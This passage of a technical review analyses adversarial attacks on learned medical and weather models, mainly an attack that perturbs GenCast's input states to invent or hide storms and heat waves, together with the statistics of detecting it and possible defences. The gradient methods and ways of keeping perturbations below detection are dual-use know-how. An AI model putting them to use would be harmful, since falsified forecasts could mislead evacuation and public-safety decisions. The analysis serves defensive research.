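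The model's uncertainty can also be used to choose which traces a cardiologist inspects. A single network's confidence is a poor guide, since some of the altered traces in the 2019 study received the wrong label with 100% confidence. Wiedeman and Wang measured uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble. Averaged over all possible thresholds, their ensemble with different features and frequencies marked 67% of its wrong answers as uncertain at ε = 50, compared with 17% for the ordinary ensemble. At ε = 10 it marked only 32%. In a simulation where half the traces were altered and clinicians always corrected the uncertain ones, this ensemble left fewer errors than the ordinary one. An informed attacker would try to make the networks agree on a wrong label, as Carlini and Wagner did with images.

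### Conditions that cardiologists do not read from a trace

Some newer models report conditions that a cardiologist can't confirm by looking at the curve. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) reviews models that estimate potassium levels, detect a weak heart muscle, or predict atrial fibrillation from a trace with a normal rhythm. The best-established models detect a low *ejection fraction*, which means that the left ventricle pumps out too little of its blood at each beat. A 2019 model identified 86.3% of patients with this condition and correctly ruled it out in 85.7% of the others.

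An ultrasound scan can show whether such a result is right. In EAGLE, a randomised trial in primary care, clinicians who received the model's results found more cases and ordered more scans for patients with a positive result, without a large increase in scans overall. A scan would therefore probably correct a false positive created by an attacker, but clinicians would probably not order one after a false negative. Suppose 2% of 10,000 patients have a low ejection fraction. With the 2019 model's error rates, about 1,570 patients would test positive and need a scan, while 27 of the 200 with a low ejection fraction would test negative. To find those 27, or any others whose traces an attacker had altered, the hospital would have to scan the remaining 8,430 patients.

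A normal scan doesn't prove that a positive result was a mistake. Shaulian and colleagues report that patients with a positive result and a normal ejection fraction were more likely to develop the condition later. When a model predicts future atrial fibrillation, there may be nothing to confirm on the day of the recording. The doctor can compare the prediction with a second, independent model's, or have the patient wear a monitor for a few weeks. But atrial fibrillation comes and goes, so a normal rhythm during those weeks doesn't rule it out.

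## Weather forecasts and whether a false one can be recognised

If a model predicts a hurricane for Thursday, the authorities may have to decide on Tuesday whether to evacuate a city, before anyone can know whether the forecast is right. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck examine how an attacker could exploit this. They falsified the data the weather model GenCast starts from, calculated how often a statistical test would detect the changes, and compared the false forecasts with the originals.

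### From observations to a grid

A model like GenCast starts from a *state* of the atmosphere, not directly from thermometer readings or satellite signals. A state is a grid of points around the globe with values for temperature, wind, pressure and other variables at each point. At the study's one-degree resolution, it has 65,160 points and more than 5 million values. The observations come from land stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and nearly a hundred satellites, with the satellites supplying about 90% of the data. Hardly any observations fall exactly on a grid point.

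Weather centres merge the observations into a state by *data assimilation*. They begin with a short-range forecast made from the previous state and adjust it to fit the new observations. For a single value *x*, this amounts to minimising

(*x* − *b*)²/σ_b² + Σ (*x* − *y*ᵢ)²/σᵢ²,

where *b* is the short-range forecast, the *y*ᵢ are the observations, and each σ is the typical size of the corresponding error. The error in *b* is the *background error*. If the short-range forecast gives 20 °C and an equally reliable satellite reports 22 °C, the merged value is 21 °C. With a hundred equally reliable satellites, a false report from one of them that is 1 degree too high raises the merged value by only about 0.01 degrees.

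Before merging observations, the centres compare them with others nearby in space and time and reject values too far from the best available estimate. Like the check on the two thermometers, these checks have to tolerate ordinary errors, so an attacker can make changes much smaller than those errors with little risk of detection. Unlike a perfect attack in the linear power-grid model, which adds nothing to the residual, these changes do add to the errors, but by less than the errors normally vary.

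### Steering a diffusion model

GenCast predicts the weather 12 hours ahead from the current and previous states, then uses its prediction as input for the next step. It is a *diffusion model*, so each prediction begins as random noise, which the model removes in 40 stages. Different initial noise gives different forecasts, and forecasters run several to see the range of possible weather.

The attacker chooses a place, a time and a variable, and adds perturbations δ to the two input states *X*ₜ and *X*ₜ₋₁. He looks for the perturbations that minimise

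*A*(*f*(*X*ₜ + δₜ, *X*ₜ₋₁ + δₜ₋₁)),

where *f* is the forecast and *A* measures how far it is from what he wants. To produce a storm over London, for example, *A* could be minus the lowest wind speed predicted between 51° and 52° north and between 1° west and 1° east. Minimising *A* then raises the wind across the whole area.

Imgrund and colleagues require the perturbation of each variable to average zero over the grid and to have a standard deviation of at most ε. They require the zero mean because an attacker who controls a small part of the data could hardly shift the global average. After each step of the search, the program subtracts the mean and shrinks the perturbation if it exceeds the limit. These rules limit the size of the changes but not their number, so the attack may change every value on the grid. The paper's abstract mentions altering less than 0.1% of the measurements, but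 in the experiments that percentage describes the added noise.

The search needs the gradient of *A*, and calculating it through 40 stages for each of several predictions would take too much computation. Two earlier attacks on diffusion models, AdvDM for image generators and DP-Attacker for robot control, avoid this by picking one noise level at random and removing all the noise at once. The forecast responds strongly to the perturbation at high noise levels and barely at low ones, so the gradient varies a lot from one step to the next. The new attack uses one high and one low level in every calculation and removes the noise in two stages, which is closer to how GenCast works. When Imgrund and colleagues used a single random level instead, the attack changed the forecast wind by 41% less, the temperature by 28% less and the precipitation by 66% less. A better gradient therefore lets the attacker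 cause the same error with a smaller perturbation.

### Extreme weather for a hundred cities

For the main experiment, Imgrund and colleagues randomly chose 100 of the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and a date in 2022 for each. They altered the atmospheric states from two days earlier so that the forecast showed extreme wind, heat or rain there. To define "extreme", they found the largest departure from the seasonal normal in each year at each grid point, took the 99th percentile of these yearly maxima, and averaged the percentiles over the globe. The same thresholds apply to every city, so a forecast that counts as extreme in the study may not be extreme for that city.

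The largest permitted "increase in noise" was 0.25%, chosen to be less than the average satellite's share of the error. On average, about 0.08% was enough to produce a forecast of extreme wind or heat, and less than 0.05% was enough for extreme rain. At the full 0.25%, the attack added 30.7 metres per second to the predicted wind, 24.6 °C to the temperature, or 221 millimetres to the rain over 12 hours. A forecast 25 degrees too warm would look absurd in most cities, so a careful attacker would add less noise to make the forecast believable, which would also make the input harder to check.

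### A test for excess noise

Imgrund and colleagues regard the existing quality checks as too weak to detect such changes and consider an ideal defender instead. This defender knows the variance of the normal errors, σ_b², which never changes. If the attacker adds independent noise with variance ε², the total variance becomes σ_b² + ε². A *chi-square test for variance* raises an alarm if the variance of the errors is significantly greater than σ_b².

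For each target, Imgrund and colleagues estimated how much noise each attack needs to reach the extreme threshold, extrapolating beyond 0.25% where necessary. The table gives the probability that the test would detect that much noise.

| Attack | Wind | Temperature | Precipitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |
| DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| New attack | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

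All three attacks cause the same forecast error, so the test detects the older ones because they need more noise to cause it.

### What the detection rates depend on

The power of the test depends on how many values it examines. Suppose a state contains *N* independent, normally distributed errors *d*ᵢ. The test calculates

*S* = Σ *d*ᵢ²/σ_b².

Without an attack, *S* has a mean of *N* and a standard deviation of √(2*N*). If the attacker raises the variance by a fraction *r*, where *r* = ε²/σ_b², the mean rises by *rN*, or *r*√(*N*/2) standard deviations. With an alarm threshold *z* standard deviations above the normal mean, the detection rate for small *r* is approximately

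Φ(*r*√(*N*/2) − *z*),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. The defender needs four times as many values to detect a variance increase half as large.

The formula needs values for *r* and *z*, and the study doesn't give a definite value for either. In the optimisation problem, ε is the standard deviation of the perturbation, but the results are given as an "increase in noise", which could also mean an increase in the total error. The next table shows how much the result depends on which meaning is used, for 5 million values and an assumed false alarm rate of one in 1,000 (*z* = 3.09).

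| Possible meaning of "0.08%" | Perturbation relative to background error | Detection rate | States needed to detect half the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The perturbation's standard deviation is 0.08% of the background error's | 0.08% | 0.1% | about 9 million |
| The variance of the total error rises by 0.08% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 6 |
| The standard deviation of the total error rises by 0.08% | 4.0% | 29% | 2 |

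At two states a day, collecting nine million states would take more than 12,000 years, while collecting six would take three days. If "0.08%" refers to the perturbation itself, this test could not detect the attack in practice. But that reading does not fit well with the results for DP-Attacker, which on average reached the temperature threshold with less than 0.25% noise. A perturbation that small would hardly ever set off the alarm, but the reported detection rate is 45.85%. The percentages therefore probably describe the total error, and the perturbations are much larger than those figures. The variance increase of 0.08% gives a detection rate close to the published 3%, but with a different false alarm rate, the other increase would fit instead.

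Imgrund and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate, but their results imply an upper limit. A test for increased variance detects an attack at least as often as it raises a false alarm. So if they used the same threshold for all three variables, the false alarm rate was at most 0.20%, which was the detection rate for precipitation. With two states a day, that is at most one false alarm in 250 days. A weather centre could probably tolerate one every ten days, a rate of 5%. If every target needed the same amount of noise, then by the formula, raising the false alarm rate from 0.20% to 5% would raise the detection rate from 3.07% to about 26%. The gain would be smaller if the 3.07% came mostly from a few targets that needed unusually large perturbations.

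So the published rates do not show that the ideal test would fail at every reasonable threshold, or what share of its alarms would be real. The case against using the test in practice is stronger. Errors at neighbouring grid points tend to be similar, so 5 million values contain much less information than 5 million independent ones. The defender also has to know the normal variance very precisely. If it is 1% higher than he believes, *S* is about 16 standard deviations too high, and the alarm sounds for every state even without an attack.

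A different test might still do better. The limit on the perturbation applies to the whole globe, so the attacker can concentrate changes near the target. If he put them all into one hundredth of the values, the variance there would rise by 100*r*, and a test of those values alone would have a signal ten times as strong. The study doesn't give the spatial distribution of the perturbations, so it's unclear how much better a local test would be. Imgrund and colleagues also note that their attack ignores strict physical relations between variables, which a defender could check. But measurement errors make genuine data violate these relations too, and real extreme weather is anomalous by definition, so such checks would also cause false alarms.

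### Storms and heat removed from the forecast

A forecaster who looks at the output may notice an attack that a test of the input misses. Imgrund and colleagues altered GenCast's forecasts of three historical events by adding at most 0.25% noise to the input states from two and a half days before each event's peak.

Cyclone Amphan struck India, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka in May 2020. The unaltered forecast correctly predicts heavy rain over land. In the altered forecast, the storm drops its rain over the sea and weakens before it reaches the coast. Storms sometimes weaken like this, and the intermediate states show it happening gradually, so no one could tell from the forecast alone that it is false.

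The attack on the European heat wave of 2006 was less convincing. It removed the heat, but the forecast showed 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which a forecaster would surely question during a record heat wave. The temperatures were this low because the attack minimised them. Imgrund and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead aim for a specific temperature, such as an ordinary 20 °C. The forecast was therefore implausible because of the chosen target, and we can infer little from it about whether a better attack would be visible.

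For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, researchers used an attack to lower the predicted wind near New Orleans and raise it at another point on the coast. The predicted track moved to the new location. The attack targeted only the wind, but the researchers located the storm's centre by its lowest air pressure, so the model had adjusted the pressure to match.

Learned weather models are good at producing coherent forecasts from poor input. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025) found that FourCastNetv2 turned even random starting conditions into cohesive weather patterns. A forecast can therefore look physically reasonable even when its input was false, so its coherence is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the data.

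Imgrund and colleagues themselves judged whether the three forecasts were plausible and did not show them to forecasters. A fair test would mix altered forecasts with genuine ones, including genuine ones that turned out wrong, and give forecasters their usual aids, such as satellite pictures and earlier forecasts for the same day. Those aids might matter more than how the map looks. If every forecast since Sunday has shown a cyclone reaching the coast on Thursday, a new forecast on Tuesday that left it out would be suspicious, however natural the map looked.

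### A second forecast

A forecasting centre could check GenCast against a conventional, physics-based model whenever GenCast predicts extreme weather. This might expose an invented hurricane, but if an attacker has removed a real hurricane from the forecast, GenCast predicts ordinary weather and nobody runs the check. Imgrund and colleagues reject this defence partly for that reason. They add that a disagreement between the two forecasts proves neither an attack nor an error, since learned models have sometimes predicted extreme events earlier and more accurately than conventional ones.

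Running the conventional model every time would close the gap, but it takes a supercomputer. Learned models can produce a forecast in under ten minutes on a single computer, so a centre that switched to GenCast to save computing costs would lose much of the saving. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has both a conventional model and a learned one, and a centre in that position would have to decide whether to keep the conventional one.

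The centre also needs a rule for when the models disagree. Suppose each model predicts 80% of extreme events two days ahead, and their misses are independent. Out of 100 events, both models predict 64, only one predicts 32, and neither predicts 4. If the centre issues a warning whenever either model predicts an event, it warns of 96. An attacker who hides every event from GenCast but can't influence the conventional model reduces this only to 80, but he can cause a false warning by deceiving GenCast alone. If the centre warns only when both models predict an event, he can't fabricate one that way, but he can conceal any event by deceiving GenCast. Forecasters could examine each disagreement instead, but the models would disagree on 32 of every 100 events even without an attack, so a false forecast wouldn't stand out.

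All this assumes that the conventional forecast stays correct, even though both models would normally start from the same falsified state. The conventional forecast should barely change if the perturbation exploits a peculiarity of GenCast, but even a good conventional model will go wrong if the atmosphere itself is highly sensitive to the perturbation. Imgrund and colleagues report no test of this assumption.

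The nearest evidence comes from research that alters starting states to improve forecasts. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) optimised 732 starting states for GraphCast, another learned model, and then tested them on a third, Pangu-Weather. Compared with ordinary four-day forecasts, the error measure fell by an average of 62% for GraphCast and 21% for Pangu-Weather. Much of the benefit was evidently specific to GraphCast, which is encouraging for a defender, but some carried over. Less might carry over to a conventional model, which differs more from GraphCast than Pangu-Weather does. But an attacker could look for perturbations that work on several models. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) already uses GenCast to search for physically plausible changes to the atmosphere instead of changes that exploit a model's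 flaws. If such changes are physically sound, a conventional model should respond to them too.

In *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a white paper written for ECMWF, Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) discuss the GenCast attack and are more optimistic about using several models. They argue that there may be no perturbation within the normal noise that deceives all of them, and that a wide spread between the forecasts could warn the user, but they offer no experiment to support this. They also consider attacks on conventional models unfeasible because of the cost and time. They may be right, but these obstacles are practical, not fundamental. According to *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), *adjoint models*, which calculate how a forecast responds to its starting state,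 also allow gradient descent, although the search may get stuck.

### Attacks on other weather models

Later attacks have tried to make the perturbation harder to notice, with mixed results. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked FourCastNet, an earlier version of the model in the Hurricane Florence study. When they put no limits on the perturbation, they made the model's forecast for the next day resemble the weather five days ahead. They concede that a meteorologist could readily detect this attack, because the weather fields would develop inconsistently.

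Arif and colleagues then restricted the changes to the temperature near the ground, or to that temperature over part of South America, and added penalties for abrupt transitions and unrealistic values. The penalty for abrupt transitions turned an obvious patch on the map into a diffuse change. But the regional attack no longer matched its target well, perhaps because the model mixes information from neighbouring areas. The restricted attack left wind and pressure unchanged, although both are related to temperature. They treat this as an advantage because fewer fields look odd, but checking the relations between variables might reveal the attack.

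Arif and colleagues report that their perturbations were smaller overall than random noise to which FourCastNet is robust. The global temperature change was 0.565 times the size of the noise, and the regional one was 0.105 times. These ratios compare a change in one variable with noise in all 20, and the regional change covered only about 6% of the grid. Within the altered values, the typical change was therefore about 2.5 times the noise for the global attack and about twice the noise for the regional one. A test that examined the temperature field separately would have a much better chance of detecting these attacks than the ratios suggest.

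In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) separate the data into components that vary at different scales in space and time, and control the size of the perturbation in each. They report that the altered inputs stay close to the originals while the forecast moves towards the chosen target. In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, Froelich and Engelke (2026) found that standard attacks on GraphCast could steer a tropical cyclone, but the resulting storms had unrealistic gradients of temperature and wind. An expert might notice these gradients, but ordinary GraphCast forecasts also tend to blur intense storms. Froelich and Engelke are looking for ways to make the storms more realistic for use in research, which would also help an attacker.

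### What a real attacker would still need

The GenCast attack requires the model's parameters, which is a realistic assumption at present because many leading weather models are public. Keeping the parameters secret would help, because a weather centre produces only one forecast per time step. Imgrund and colleagues calculate that even 1,000 queries, which is few for a black-box attack, would take 500 days at one query every 12 hours. An attacker could instead train a substitute model on the published forecasts, but this would be slow because the attacker can't choose the inputs.

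The attacker also has to prepare the perturbation before he knows the states he will alter. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that he could base it on a forecast from earlier states. Their published algorithm starts from the actual states, so the success rates probably don't include the loss from using a forecast.

A bigger gap is that the experiments alter the merged grid, which no satellite operator can write to. The attacker would have to falsify the satellite's raw observations so that data assimilation turns them into the right pattern. Imgrund and colleagues argue that their noise limit is conservative for one satellite. This supports the size of the perturbation, but doesn't show that the attacker could produce its exact shape. Assimilation combines the attacker's data with other observations and spreads each one's effect over neighbouring points, and the experiments don't test whether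 the pattern would survive this.

The attack may also have to continue for days, because a new forecast arrives at every time step. If the next one starts from genuine data, it may show the missing storm again before anyone has acted on the false forecast. To prevent that, the attacker has to falsify each new state, and his small changes have less time to grow as the event approaches. Continuing the attack could also help him, because each merged state partly depends on the previous one. He might spread even smaller changes over a longer period, although a test that accumulated errors over time would then have more data.

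Mahendran and colleagues know of no such attack outside theoretical settings and think one would take considerable expertise and sustained effort. They recommend monitoring the input and checking its physical plausibility, even though some attacks may pass, because the checks limit what an attacker can do. Imgrund and colleagues go further and conclude that weather services should delay large-scale use of learned models unless they can fully trust their data sources.

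The merged grid may not remain an obstacle to attackers. ECMWF is experimenting with models that predict the weather directly from observations, without separate data assimilation. An attacker with access to such a model could compute the gradient for each satellite reading without having to work out how assimilation would change the perturbation.
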